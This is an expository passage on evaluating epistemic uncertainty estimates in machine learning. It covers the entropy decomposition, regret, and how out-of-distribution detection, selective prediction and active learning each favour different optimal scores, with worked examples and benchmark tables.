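# Downstream tasks as tests of epistemic uncertainty estimates

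## Epistemic uncertainty and why it cannot be checked directly

Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a prediction's uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. The rest of the total uncertainty is aleatoric, which comes from randomness or ambiguity in the outcome and does not shrink with more data of the same kind. The distinction came into machine learning from risk analysis and reliability engineering, and many methods now give each prediction a number meant to measure its epistemic uncertainty. A clinic could use this number to decide which scans a doctor should look at, and a laboratory could use it to choose which samples to label when labeling is expensive.

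Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give each answer a 50% chance in both cases. A dictionary would answer the second question, but no amount of study would answer the first unless it made the physics of the toss predictable.

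Estimates of epistemic uncertainty are harder to check than ordinary predictions. An image dataset records what each picture shows, so anyone can count a classifier's mistakes, but no dataset records how much a given classifier has failed to learn about a picture. Researchers therefore test the estimates indirectly, mostly by using them in some task and measuring performance on it.

### Predictive distributions and the entropy decomposition

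A classifier usually outputs a predictive distribution, which gives a probability for each possible answer, such as 80% healthy and 20% diseased. A single distribution doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes from chance, as with a coin flip, or from lack of knowledge, as with the meaning of an unfamiliar Swahili word. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with two learners. One knows that a coin is fair. The other knows nothing about the coin's bias and treats every possible bias as equally likely. Both give heads a probability of one half, because averaging over the possible biases hides the second learner's ignorance.

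To recover the difference, a method has to keep the individual predictions it averages. A Bayesian method weights many candidate settings of the model's parameters by how plausible each is given the training data (the weights form the "posterior"), then averages their predictions. The spread among those predictions reflects the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

The usual way to put numbers on this uses entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. For a yes/no question with probability p of yes, the entropy in bits is −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). It is 0 when the answer is certain and 1 when the two answers are equally likely. Depeweg and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, split it as follows:

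entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the single predictions + mutual information

The left side is total uncertainty. The first term on the right represents aleatoric uncertainty, because it is the uncertainty that would remain on average if we knew which candidate was correct. The second term, the mutual information between the label and the parameters, represents epistemic uncertainty. It measures how much we would expect to learn about which candidate is correct by seeing the label.

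Two small ensembles show how the split works. Each consists of two models that answer the same yes/no question.

| | Member 1, probability of yes | Member 2, probability of yes | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Ensemble B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

The two ensembles have the same average prediction, but they are unsure for different reasons. In ensemble A, both members treat the question as a coin toss, so a label would not favour either of them. In ensemble B, each member is fairly confident, but they disagree. A yes label would make member 2 nine times as plausible as member 1, so a label helps show which member is right.

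The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is arithmetically exact, but what it measures is open to dispute. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as aleatoric under one choice of model and input features and as epistemic under another. In a simple example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, two classes overlap when the model is given one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added, so the noise that looked irreducible came from a missing measurement.

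Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) go further in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, questioning the two measures and the idea that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to the total.

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, raise what seems to me the more practical objection. Mutual information is often read as the amount by which uncertainty would fall if the model saw unlimited data. They show that it only estimates that amount, using the model's own simulation of future data. Even in very simple simulated problems, where they could do the Bayesian calculation exactly, the estimate was poor when the model had seen few examples, which is when epistemic uncertainty matters most. It improved as the data grew.

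### The methods that recur

The decomposition needs several predictions for each input, and an exact Bayesian average over all settings of a neural network's parameters is out of reach for all but the simplest networks. Methods differ mainly in what they substitute for it. Six families come up repeatedly in the tests:

- The plain softmax baseline is one ordinary network. Its last step, the softmax, turns raw scores into probabilities, and the uncertainty score is their entropy, or one minus the largest of them. With a single prediction per input there is no disagreement to measure.
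- A deep ensemble consists of several networks that train separately. Their averaged output is the prediction, and their disagreement is the epistemic estimate.
- MC dropout runs one network many times on the same input, each time with a random selection of its units switched off, and uses the spread of the results.
- Mean-field variational inference gives every weight in the network a bell curve with its own centre and width, treats the weights as independent, and fits the curves to approximate the posterior. Sampling from the curves yields the several predictions. The method doubles the number of quantities to learn.
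- Evidential networks output the parameters of a distribution over class probabilities, so that one pass through the network gives both a prediction and a measure of how firm it is.
- Deterministic single-pass methods also run the network once. Many of them score an input by how far its internal representation lies from those of the training examples.

Gillis and Trappenberg rate deep ensembles as the gold standard among these, though ensembles require a lot of computation. They find that some single-pass methods also reach the top tier at recognising unfamiliar inputs. They also cite studies that computed a reference posterior by very computationally intensive sampling and confirmed that approximations requiring less computation often differ substantially from it. A method's Bayesian basis is therefore weak evidence that its uncertainty estimates are right.

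### Regret, and what one label leaves out

Checking an epistemic uncertainty estimate directly requires a real-world quantity that the estimate should match. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, propose regret, the avoidable part of the error, as this quantity. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) build a benchmark on regret in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*.

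Suppose we know the true probability of each answer for a given input. The true risk at that input is the model's average loss when answers occur with these probabilities. The Bayes risk is the average loss of the best possible predictor, which knows these probabilities. Regret is the true risk minus the Bayes risk.

Paplhám and colleagues give an example with two classes, where the true probability of "cat" is 0.9 and the model predicts 0.55. Under log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer, the true risk is about 0.62 nats (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). The Bayes risk is about 0.33, because even a perfect predictor can't tell which one case in ten is not a cat. The regret is the difference, about 0.29. If the loss instead counts wrong answers, the regret is zero, since the model already picks the more likely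 class. How much a model has left to learn therefore depends on the loss function.

Franc and Paplham show that for a Bayesian predictor under log loss, the mutual information in the entropy decomposition equals the expected regret under the posterior. For example, suppose that one of Ensemble B's two members is exactly right and that each is equally likely to be the right one. The ensemble predicts 0.5, and its regret is 0.53 bits whichever member is right, which equals the mutual information in the table.

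This is a good reason to use mutual information, but the estimate still needs checking because the expectation is over the model's own posterior, which can be wrong. If the true probability of yes were 0.9 and both members of ensemble A predicted 0.5, the epistemic score would be 0 bits but the actual regret would be 0.53 bits, and the error could not be detected from the ensemble alone.

An ordinary dataset would not reveal it either, because it has only one label per input. Suppose the picture from the cat example is labeled "cat". The model gave that answer a probability of 0.55, so its loss is 0.60 nats. The avoidable part of that loss, the regret, depends on the true probability of cat, which cannot be determined from a single label. The regret is zero if the true probability is 0.55, 0.29 nats if it is 0.9, and the full 0.60 nats if every competent person would say cat.

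Averaging over many inputs only partly solves the problem. The average loss on a test set estimates the average true risk, which includes an unknown Bayes risk. The Bayes risk is the same for two models tested on the same inputs, so the difference in their average loss estimates the difference in their average regret. This shows which model predicts better, but not whether a model has more left to learn about one input than about another, which is what an epistemic uncertainty score is meant to indicate.

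### Four indirect checks

According to *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), researchers generally fall back on practical tasks because this ground truth is missing. Each task ranks inputs from least to most uncertain by their uncertainty score, a single number for each input. Three of the tasks are standard, and the fourth needs special data.

The dataset-separation test, usually called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, mixes held-out inputs from the training distribution with inputs from a foreign dataset and checks whether the foreign ones get higher scores. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, reason that an input from a distribution the model has never seen is the prototypical case of ignorance, so a proper epistemic score should be higher there. The usual measure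 is AUROC, the probability that a random foreign input scores higher than a random familiar one, with ties counting one half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The test needs no labels on the foreign data, which helps explain its popularity.

Selective prediction lets a model withhold its predictions on the inputs where it is most uncertain. Coverage is the share of inputs on which it still predicts, and selective risk is the average error on those inputs. Suppose a model misclassifies 100 of 1,000 scans. If it withholds its predictions on the 200 most uncertain scans and 40 errors remain among the other 800, coverage is 80% and selective risk has fallen from 10% to 5%. Plotting selective risk at every coverage gives the risk–coverage curve, which researchers often summarize by the area under it. Many studies rank inputs by total uncertainty, since both noise in the data and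 the model's lack of knowledge can cause errors. Others rank by epistemic uncertainty alone, on the assumption that it should be higher for misclassified inputs. That assumption is shaky for inputs like the coin toss, where a model with nothing left to learn is still wrong half the time.

In active learning, the model chooses which unlabelled examples people should label next. It starts from a small labelled set, uses a score to pick a batch of examples, and trains again once they are labelled. A good score should produce an accurate model from fewer labels. This score is called the acquisition function, and a standard choice is mutual information, known here as BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement). Of the three standard checks, active learning uses epistemic uncertainty most directly, because labelling an example whose label is mostly random teaches the model little.

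The fourth check measures regret itself on data where many people labelled the same input. CIFAR-10H, for example, has about fifty human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. The share of people who chose each class approximates the true probabilities, so we can estimate the regret for each photograph and check whether the score is high where the regret is high. The approximation is imperfect because people can share a mistake, and few such datasets exist.

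### What depends on the choice of check

For someone deploying a system, it can be dangerous to treat a method's success on one of these four checks as evidence that it will do well on the others, even though the checks can seem to measure the same quality.

*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner et al., 2022) describes a screening setting in which a model checks retinal scans for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. If the model's uncertainty is below a threshold, its diagnosis goes through without review. Otherwise, a doctor looks at the scan. The harm comes from confident mistakes that no doctor reviews, so the uncertainty score should be high on the scans that the model would misdiagnose.

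Now suppose that the clinic picked its method because the score separates retinal scans from other kinds of image almost perfectly. That test doesn't measure how the score ranks retinal scans against each other, and the clinic will only use it on retinal scans. Even with an AUROC of 0.99 on the test, the score could be high for a clear scan because it came from a new camera, and low for a misread scan because it looked like thousands of others. The clinic would then send the clear scan to the doctor and let the misread one through.

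The reverse mistake is also possible. A score may send the right scans to the doctor because it picks out blurred images on which experts disagree. A team that used the same score to decide which scans to label next would then spend its budget on images from which the model would learn little.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of downstream task can change which method looks best. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Hofman and colleagues found that a plain single network was highly competitive at selective prediction, but that deep ensembles and several other methods clearly beat it at telling ImageNet photographs from very different images. A developer who saw only the first result could reasonably decide that an ensemble wasn't worth the extra computation, but would choose one after seeing only the second.

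Bickford Smith and colleagues conclude that uncertainty alone does not reliably show whether a model deserves trust, and that people need some external evidence before they rely on it. Paplhám and colleagues add that this evidence has to match the intended use. They prove that different scores do best on different tests even when every relevant probability is known, and they ask researchers to state which decision an epistemic estimate is meant to support.

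## The score that would be perfect for each test

Suppose we knew the true probability of each answer for every input, and how often each input occurs. Real datasets don't include this information. With it, we could work out which ranking of the inputs gives the best possible result on each test. A score that produced this ranking would be perfect for that test. The choice of test matters because, in general, no single score is perfect for every test. A few short derivations show why no such score exists.

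The perfect scores use the true risk T, the Bayes risk A and the regret E from the previous section, where T = A + E. All three are true values, which a model can only estimate.

### Selective prediction and the true risk

Suppose withholding a prediction incurs a fixed loss, such as the price of a doctor's time, and predicting at an input incurs an average loss of T. The choice at one input doesn't affect the loss at any other, so the rule with the lowest average loss is to predict where T is at most the loss from withholding, and to withhold elsewhere. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, described the optimum rule of this kind for pattern recognition. If the loss from a doctor's review is a tenth of the loss from a wrong diagnosis, the model should answer only when its chance of error is at most 10%.

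Clinics rarely set a penalty for withholding a prediction. They are more likely to fix the coverage, because their doctors can read only a limited number of scans, or to cap the error rate among the predictions they keep. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) puts these variants in one framework. In each, the best rule is a threshold on T, and only the cutoff changes. For fixed coverage, if a rule keeps an input with T = 0.3 and withholds an equally common one with T = 0.1, swapping the two lowers the selective risk without changing the coverage. Ranking by T leaves no such swap, so it gives the lowest possible risk–coverage curve.

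Since T contains A in full, a flawless measure of epistemic uncertainty would lose this test to a flawless measure of total uncertainty.

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, show that the uncertainty score for selective prediction should come from the same loss that grades the kept predictions. For example, suppose one input has probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for three possible answers, and another has 0.55, 0.225 and 0.225. If the clinic counts wrong answers, it should withhold the first input before the second, because the first has a 50% chance of error and the second 45%. Entropy, which is the right score under log loss, would withhold the second input before the first, because the second has an entropy of 1.44 bits and the first 1 bit.

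The derivation assumes true probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain estimation errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Every trained network's probabilities contain such errors, so a network that applies the rule to them may not achieve the ideal score that the derivation gives.

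### The epistemic reject option and the regret

Franc and Paplham change what a kept prediction costs. In their version, a kept prediction costs on average only its regret, and withholding costs a fixed amount δ, so the same input-by-input comparison says to predict where E ≤ δ. A learner doesn't know the true E. The theorem they prove therefore uses the regret that the learner expects under its posterior, and this expected regret takes a different form for each loss:

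- Under log loss it is the mutual information, as in the previous section.
- Under squared error it is the variance of the candidate models' predicted averages.
- When the loss counts wrong answers, it is the average of the candidates' own highest probabilities, minus the highest probability in the averaged prediction. For Ensemble B from the previous section, whose members gave "yes" 0.1 and 0.9, that is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4.

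A rule based on E keeps very noisy inputs as long as nobody could predict them better. This would suit a clinic where the doctor has exactly the same information as the model, since review can't improve the answer on a scan that is ambiguous to everyone. The rule would work badly if the doctor could order a second scan.

Franc and Paplham tested the rule on simulated data from random cubic curves with noise of known size, averaging the results over 3,000 trials. Ranking by expected regret left the least regret among the kept predictions at every training set size. With little data, ranking by total uncertainty did almost as well, because epistemic uncertainty made up most of the total. With more data, the total became mostly noise and ranking by it fell further behind. The conditions were favorable, since the learner's assumptions matched the process that produced the data.

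### Limits on risk and regret together

A clinic might want two guarantees at once: at most 5% errors among the scans the model keeps, and at most 1% avoidable errors. Paplhám and colleagues prove that a single family of scores covers every such pair of limits. The rule that keeps the most inputs predicts where

(1 − λ)A + λE ≤ τ

for some weight λ between 1/2 and 1 and some cutoff τ. At λ = 1/2 the left side is half of T, which gives the ranking for ordinary selective prediction. At λ = 1 it is the regret alone. The same family also contains the best rule for a clinic that fixes its coverage and a limit on regret and then wants the lowest risk, or the other way round.

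The proof treats the limits as budgets. Suppose the best rule keeps 80% of the scans. An average risk of 5% among them amounts to a total allowance of 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, and the regret allowance is 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. Each kept scan adds the same amount to coverage, uses up T of the risk allowance and uses up E of the regret allowance. As in other budgeting problems, each allowance has a price at the optimum. Call the price of risk u and the price of regret v, with a price of zero for any limit that doesn't bind. A scan is worth keeping if

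uT + vE ≤ 1.

Because T = A + E, this is the same as uA + (u + v)E ≤ 1. Dividing by 2u + v makes the weights sum to one and gives λ = (u + v)/(2u + v). If only the risk limit binds, v is zero and λ is 1/2. If only the regret limit binds, u is zero and λ is 1.

A limit on risk puts equal weight on A and E, because regret is part of the risk. A limit on regret adds weight to E alone. Neither limit can add negative weight, so E never gets less weight than A, and no combination of the two limits would make a purely aleatoric score the best one.

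In principle, a method with good separate estimates of A and E could serve clinics with different limits by changing only λ and τ. But the theorem applies to the true A and E rather than estimates, and it assumes that ties between inputs are negligible. Ties are common if the loss counts wrong answers, because the regret is then zero wherever the model picks the most likely class. When inputs tie, the best rule may have to keep a random fraction of them.

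### Dataset separation and the density ratio

For the dataset-separation test, Paplhám and colleagues apply the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on deciding between two hypotheses. Let p_id(x) be how common an input is in the familiar data and p_ood(x) how common it is in the foreign data. Suppose a detector may wrongly flag up to 5% of the familiar data as foreign, and can choose among three kinds of input. The first makes up 1% of the familiar data and 20% of the foreign data, the second 4% and 30%, and the third 5% and 25%. Flagging the first two reaches the 5% limit and catches half of the foreign data, while flagging the third also reaches the limit but catches a quarter.

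For any allowed false positive rate, flagging the inputs with the highest density ratio p_ood(x)/p_id(x) detects the most out-of-distribution inputs, because these inputs give the most detections per false alarm. AUROC is the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate, so the density ratio also has the highest possible AUROC.

T, A and E do not appear in this ratio. Relabelling the photographs from "cat or dog" to "indoors or outdoors" and retraining the model would change the regret at most inputs but not the ratio. With unlimited training data, a sufficiently flexible model would have no regret at any input, but the two datasets would be as easy to tell apart as before. The ratio also depends on which foreign dataset the researcher picked, so the ideal score for the same familiar photograph can be high in one experiment and low in another.

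A good epistemic score can still separate foreign inputs from familiar ones well when the model's avoidable errors happen to lie where foreign inputs are common and familiar ones are rare. This is plausible for many pairs of datasets, but not guaranteed for any.

### Active learning and the expected error reduction

In 2001, Roy and McCallum, in *Toward Optimal Active Learning through Sampling Estimation of Error Reduction*, started from the result that a learner wants. The best example to label is the one that, after its label arrives and the model retrains, gives the lowest expected error on the test set. The score of a candidate x is therefore

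average T now − average T after retraining on x and its label,

where the second term also averages over the labels that x might turn out to have. Retraining doesn't change A, so this expected error reduction is the fall in average regret. Regret matters here, but it is the regret at every input that the new label would affect. The regret at x itself may count for almost nothing.

Roy and McCallum use this to explain why choosing the example the model is least certain about often selects outliers, whose labels do little to improve predictions on most of the test data.

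Nobody can compute the perfect score for a neural network. It requires the true probabilities and a retrained model for each possible label of each candidate, so choosing one example from 1,000 candidates with ten classes would take 10,000 training runs. Roy and McCallum replaced the true probabilities with the model's own and the test distribution with the unlabelled examples. To avoid full retraining, they used a simple text classifier that can add one document by updating a few word counts.

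Even the exact score is optimal only when choosing a single example to label. When choosing several, the best set may not include the best single example, and the number of possible sets is very large. *Estimating Optimal Active Learning via Model Retraining Improvement* (2015) uses the single-label version and estimates the expected reduction in loss statistically. It also shows where common rules of thumb choose poor examples.

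Sometimes the aim of active learning is to find the right parameters rather than to lower test error. The best single label for a Bayesian learner is then the one expected to reduce the entropy of the posterior most. That expected reduction is the mutual information, or BALD score, so the standard epistemic score is perfect for this form of active learning. The two aims differ because a label can settle the value of a parameter that affects few predictions.

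BALD is also a solution only when choosing a single input to label. Two nearly identical photographs may both have high scores, but after labelling one, there is little to learn from the other.

Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest why BALD can still be useful in practice. In their simulated problems, it estimated how much the next observation would reveal about the parameters more accurately than it estimated the long-run fall in uncertainty. Active learning usually involves looking only a few labels ahead, so the short-run quantity may be the relevant one. They don't claim this holds in every setting.

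### Four regions, four answers

To compare these scores, suppose a model is used on a population of inputs that contains four troublesome regions, and it has learned the other inputs well. Assume that a single label from a region removes all of that region's regret and affects nothing else.

| Region | Share of inputs | A | E | T | Density ratio | Average error removed by one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
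| Noisy | 30% | 0.30 | 0.01 | **0.31** | 0.5 | 0.003 |
| Rare but easy | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | **50** | 0.00002 |
| Isolated mistake | 1% | 0.02 | **0.25** | 0.27 | 5 | 0.0025 |
| Common mistake | 20% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.5 | **0.02** |

The last column is the share multiplied by E. Selective prediction would withhold the noisy region first, because T is highest there. The regret rule would withhold the isolated mistake. For the dataset-separation test, the highest score should go to the rare but easy region, although the model does nearly as well there as is possible. A labelling budget should go to the common mistake, because fixing a moderate error on a fifth of all inputs is worth eight times as much as fixing a large error on a hundredth of them.

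A learner meant to estimate its parameters might use that budget differently. If the model's expected regret under log loss were accurate, BALD would pick the isolated mistake and gain an eighth as much accuracy on the whole population.

The perfect score for a clinic that limits both risk and regret lies between the first two answers. At λ = 1/2, the noisy region scores 0.155 and the isolated mistake 0.135. The isolated mistake scores higher once λ passes about 0.54, which happens when the weight on regret exceeds a sixth of the weight on risk. So even a fairly weak limit on regret would change which patients the doctor sees first.

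Even the true regret, a perfect measure of avoidable error, can do badly on the separation test. Multiplying each share by its density ratio shows that the four regions hold 35% of the foreign data. The other 48.9% of familiar inputs must then correspond to the remaining 65%, a ratio of about 1.3. Ranking by density ratio achieves an AUROC of 0.65, the best possible here. Ranking by the true regret achieves 0.43, which is worse than guessing (this assumes a regret below 0.01 on the well-learned inputs). The foreign data in this example are mostly inputs that the model handles well, and a more alien dataset could easily give the opposite result.

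### A regression problem with every quantity known

Paplhám and colleagues give a less artificial demonstration, in which a fitted model predicts a number from a continuous input x between 0.01 and 1. The true curve oscillates quickly near the left end. The noise variance is 4x⁴ + 0.001, which is negligible at the left end and large at the right. Around x = 0.4, they cut the density of training examples to 2% of its normal level.

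The experiment uses a single Bayesian regression, fit to 50 training points. The model has the correct noise level and can reproduce the true curve exactly, so every optimal score can be calculated without approximation. Each score was then used to select the top 20% of 1,500 evenly spaced inputs.

Selective prediction picked inputs at the noisy end. The regret rule picked inputs where the fitted curve missed the true one, and the separation score picked inputs where training data were sparse. The two active-learning aims, lower test error and better knowledge of the parameters, led to different choices of input.

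The overlap between two selections is the number of inputs in both divided by the number in at least one. Selective prediction and regret had an overlap of 0.26, compared with about 0.11 for two random selections of this size. Selective prediction's overlap with the separation score and both active-learning scores was at most 0.01, well below chance. No other pair exceeded 0.35, at which two selections share about half of their inputs.

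Bad approximations can't explain the disagreement, because there were none. However, the authors designed the curve, the noise and the gap in the data to produce distinct regions. The example proves that the optimal scores can differ this much, but it doesn't show how often they do on natural data.

### Should the decision define the uncertainty?

If every use has its own perfect score, "epistemic uncertainty" may not name a single thing. Bickford Smith and colleagues think that the two categories, aleatoric and epistemic, are used to cover more than two distinct ideas. They propose starting with a decision and its loss, and deriving the uncertainty from those.

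Uncertainty can be measured as the lowest expected loss that any action achieves under the model's current beliefs about the answer. This is the variance when the action is to name a number and the loss is squared error, and the entropy when the action is to state probabilities and the loss is log loss. Two people with the same beliefs may therefore need different measures if they face different decisions.

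Suppose that, in screening for a disease, a missed case has a loss of 10 and an unnecessary referral has a loss of 1. If the model gives a patient a 50% chance of disease, the best action is to refer, with an expected loss of 0.5. Referral is still best at a 20% chance, but its expected loss rises to 0.8. The expected loss of the best action peaks at a chance of 1 in 11, or about 9%, where referring and dismissing are equally bad. For this clinic, a patient at that chance is the most uncertain case, and a patient at 50% is a fairly easy decision. Ranking by entropy would instead treat the 50% patient as the most uncertain.

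The reducible part of the uncertainty is the average amount by which more data would reduce it. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that this amount is undefined until someone specifies the loss, how the model learns from data, and the policy that determines which data arrive. For example, a hundred more scans from the same hospital and a hundred from a new hospital could reduce the uncertainty about a given patient by very different amounts. They also suggest paying less attention to the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty, because it refers to infinite data that nobody will collect. Estimating the effect of a realistic number of new labels would be more useful.

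They treat the model's uncertainty separately from any check against reality. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) proposes a single definition of risk that combines the two. Its bias term compares the model with the outside world, and its other terms recover the familiar uncertainty quantities. Both approaches still require choosing a loss.

One reply is that people often don't know what the later use will be. A laboratory that releases a model to thousands of hospitals can't derive a score from each hospital's loss function, and a general measure of ignorance would at least be of some use to all of them. Bickford Smith and colleagues concede that it can be hard to know what the loss should be, and mention generic substitutes for such cases.

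A score made for one decision can miss uncertainty that matters for another. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier note that their epistemic score for counting wrong answers is zero whenever all candidate models favour the same class. If one member of a two-model ensemble gives "disease" a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.9, that score is 0 because both would answer "disease". But a surgeon who operates only above 0.8 would get opposite advice from the two members. The mutual information is about 0.09 bits, so it reflects the disagreement. Regret under log loss is zero only if the predicted probabilities are exactly right, and anyone with exactly right probabilities can choose the best action under any loss. Zero regret under log loss therefore means that there is nothing left to learn for any decision that depends on this answer.

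Most uses of an uncertainty score, however, need a ranking of inputs that all have some regret, and that ranking depends on the loss. The cat picture from the previous section has a true probability of 0.9 and a prediction of 0.55. Another input might have a true probability of 0.2 and a prediction of 0.01. Log loss gives regrets of 0.29 and 0.43 nats, so the second input is worse. The Brier loss, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities, gives 0.245 and 0.07, so the cat picture is worse. If the loss counts wrong answers, both regrets are zero. A general measure of ignorance seems defensible as a default for a model with unknown users, or as a warning that some ignorance remains. A hospital can't use it to decide which ten patients to review first, because the answer depends on what the hospital stands to lose.

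### What the theory leaves open

These derivations give the best ranking of inputs for each test, but a benchmark ranks methods, and the same method can come first on two tests even if their optimal scores differ.

The optimal scores may agree on some data. If A were the same at every input, T and E would differ by a constant and produce identical rankings, so selective prediction and the regret rule would be the same test. In practice, it is enough for T and E to put the inputs in roughly the same order, which Paplhám and colleagues found on most of their datasets with repeated human labels. Similarly, if all regions were equally common and each label helped only its own region, the best example to label would be the one with the highest regret.

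Real scores are also far from perfect for any test. If one method's score is a noisier copy of another's, the noisier score will usually do worse on every test where the original beats chance, even if the perfect scores for those tests differ greatly. Tests might therefore agree about which methods are poor and disagree only about the best ones.

Many methods change the predictions as well as the score. An ensemble may have a lower selective risk than a single network because it makes fewer mistakes, even if it is no better at identifying them. The derivations assume a fixed predictor, so they don't show how much of a method's advantage comes from better predictions and how much from a better ranking.

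## Telling one dataset from another

Of the four checks, the dataset-separation test requires the least. A typical run has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on one dataset, such as CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes like airplane, cat and truck.
2. Compute the uncertainty score for photographs from the same dataset that the model did not train on.
3. Compute the score for images from a dataset with different classes, such as SVHN, a set of house-number photographs.
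4. Ignore the class labels and measure how well the score separates the two groups.

The usual measure is AUROC. If three familiar photographs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and three foreign ones score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the foreign photograph scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

Many papers also report the false-positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR@95), which describes the detector at one threshold. They define it in two ways. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, and measures the share of foreign inputs that also pass. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) sets it so that the detector catches 95% of foreign inputs, and measures the share of familiar inputs it wrongly flags.

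FPR@95 can look much worse than the AUROC. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same variance, an AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to an FPR@95 of about 43% under either definition.

### Near and far foreign sets

OpenOOD is a benchmark that tests about 40 detection methods with the same procedure. Before it, researchers often chose their own foreign sets, and some tuned their methods on the test images. Zhang and colleagues set aside foreign images for tuning. They also require that any foreign images used in training share no classes with the test images. OpenOOD's first version broke this second rule, which turned part of the test into ordinary classification.

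The benchmark divides foreign sets into near and far. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show particular objects, such as bottles and apples. The far sets contain digits, textures and scenes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied to sort foreign sets by content in this way, so Zhang and colleagues grouped them by how well existing detectors performed on them. The ImageNet labels are therefore slightly circular, since a set counts as near partly because detectors do badly on it.

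Three of the methods show how much the choice of data matters. The baseline uses the network's largest class probability. KNN measures how far an input's internal representation lies from the nearest training examples. ASH removes most of the activity in a late layer before computing a score.

| AUROC | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
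| KNN | **0.906** | **0.930** | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | **0.782** | **0.957** |

ASH is the worst of the three on CIFAR-10 and the best on ImageNet. KNN does better than the baseline on ImageNet's far sets and worse on the near ones. The labels "near" and "far" can also be misleading, since with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the baseline did worse on the far sets (0.778) than on the near ones (0.803).

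### The case for the test

A network trained on digits should be more uncertain about a picture of a shoe than about another digit, because it lacks knowledge about unfamiliar inputs. To test its uncertainty estimates, a researcher needs to know only this ordering, not the correct uncertainty for each image.

The test can also expose a score that is high for every hard input, whether ambiguous or unfamiliar. A smudged digit that could be a 4 or a 9 is hard to label, but it still belongs to the digit dataset, and such a score would flag it along with a shoe from the other dataset. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* gives this difference between ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs as the reason for using the test to judge epistemic estimates.

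*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) introduced Dirty-MNIST, a dataset built to make this mistake visible. It mixes MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with digits that have more than one plausible label. A generative network produced these ambiguous digits by blending its internal codes for two ordinary ones (*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, 2025). The foreign set is Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing.

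The entropy of a single network's prediction separated the clean digits from the ambiguous ones, as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty should. It varied widely on the clothing images, so it could not separate them from the digits.

The entropy decomposition explains why. Suppose an ensemble's two members predict 0.5 and 0.5 for an ambiguous digit (ensemble A from the first section) and 0.1 and 0.9 for a shoe (ensemble B). The total uncertainty is 1 bit in both cases, but each member has an entropy of 1 bit on the digit and only 0.47 bits on the shoe, so either member on its own would rank the digit as more uncertain. Mukhoti and colleagues prove more generally that if two inputs have about the same total uncertainty and the ensemble disagrees more about the first, at least one member must be more certain about the first, and training a single network could produce that member.

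Their own method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), uses one network but a different signal. After training, it fits one bell-shaped distribution per class to the network's internal representations and treats an input as unfamiliar if its representation falls in a sparse area. On Dirty-MNIST this separated clothing from digits, provided that the network had residual connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it) and a limit on how far each layer could stretch differences between inputs. In two older designs without these features, the representations of clothing fell among those of digits. The test was useful here because accuracy on digits would not have revealed this fault.

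Most published tests use cleaner data, though, and there the advantage largely disappears. For a five-network ensemble trained on CIFAR-10, Mukhoti and colleagues report these AUROCs for total uncertainty and for mutual information:

| Foreign set | Total uncertainty | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.977 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.921 | 0.913 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.901 | 0.909 |

CIFAR-10 contains few ambiguous photographs, so almost all of the high total uncertainty comes from unfamiliar inputs. A score that mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty therefore does as well as one that separates them. The test can reveal this mixing only when the familiar data include a fair number of ambiguous inputs.

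### Two questions that are not about foreignness

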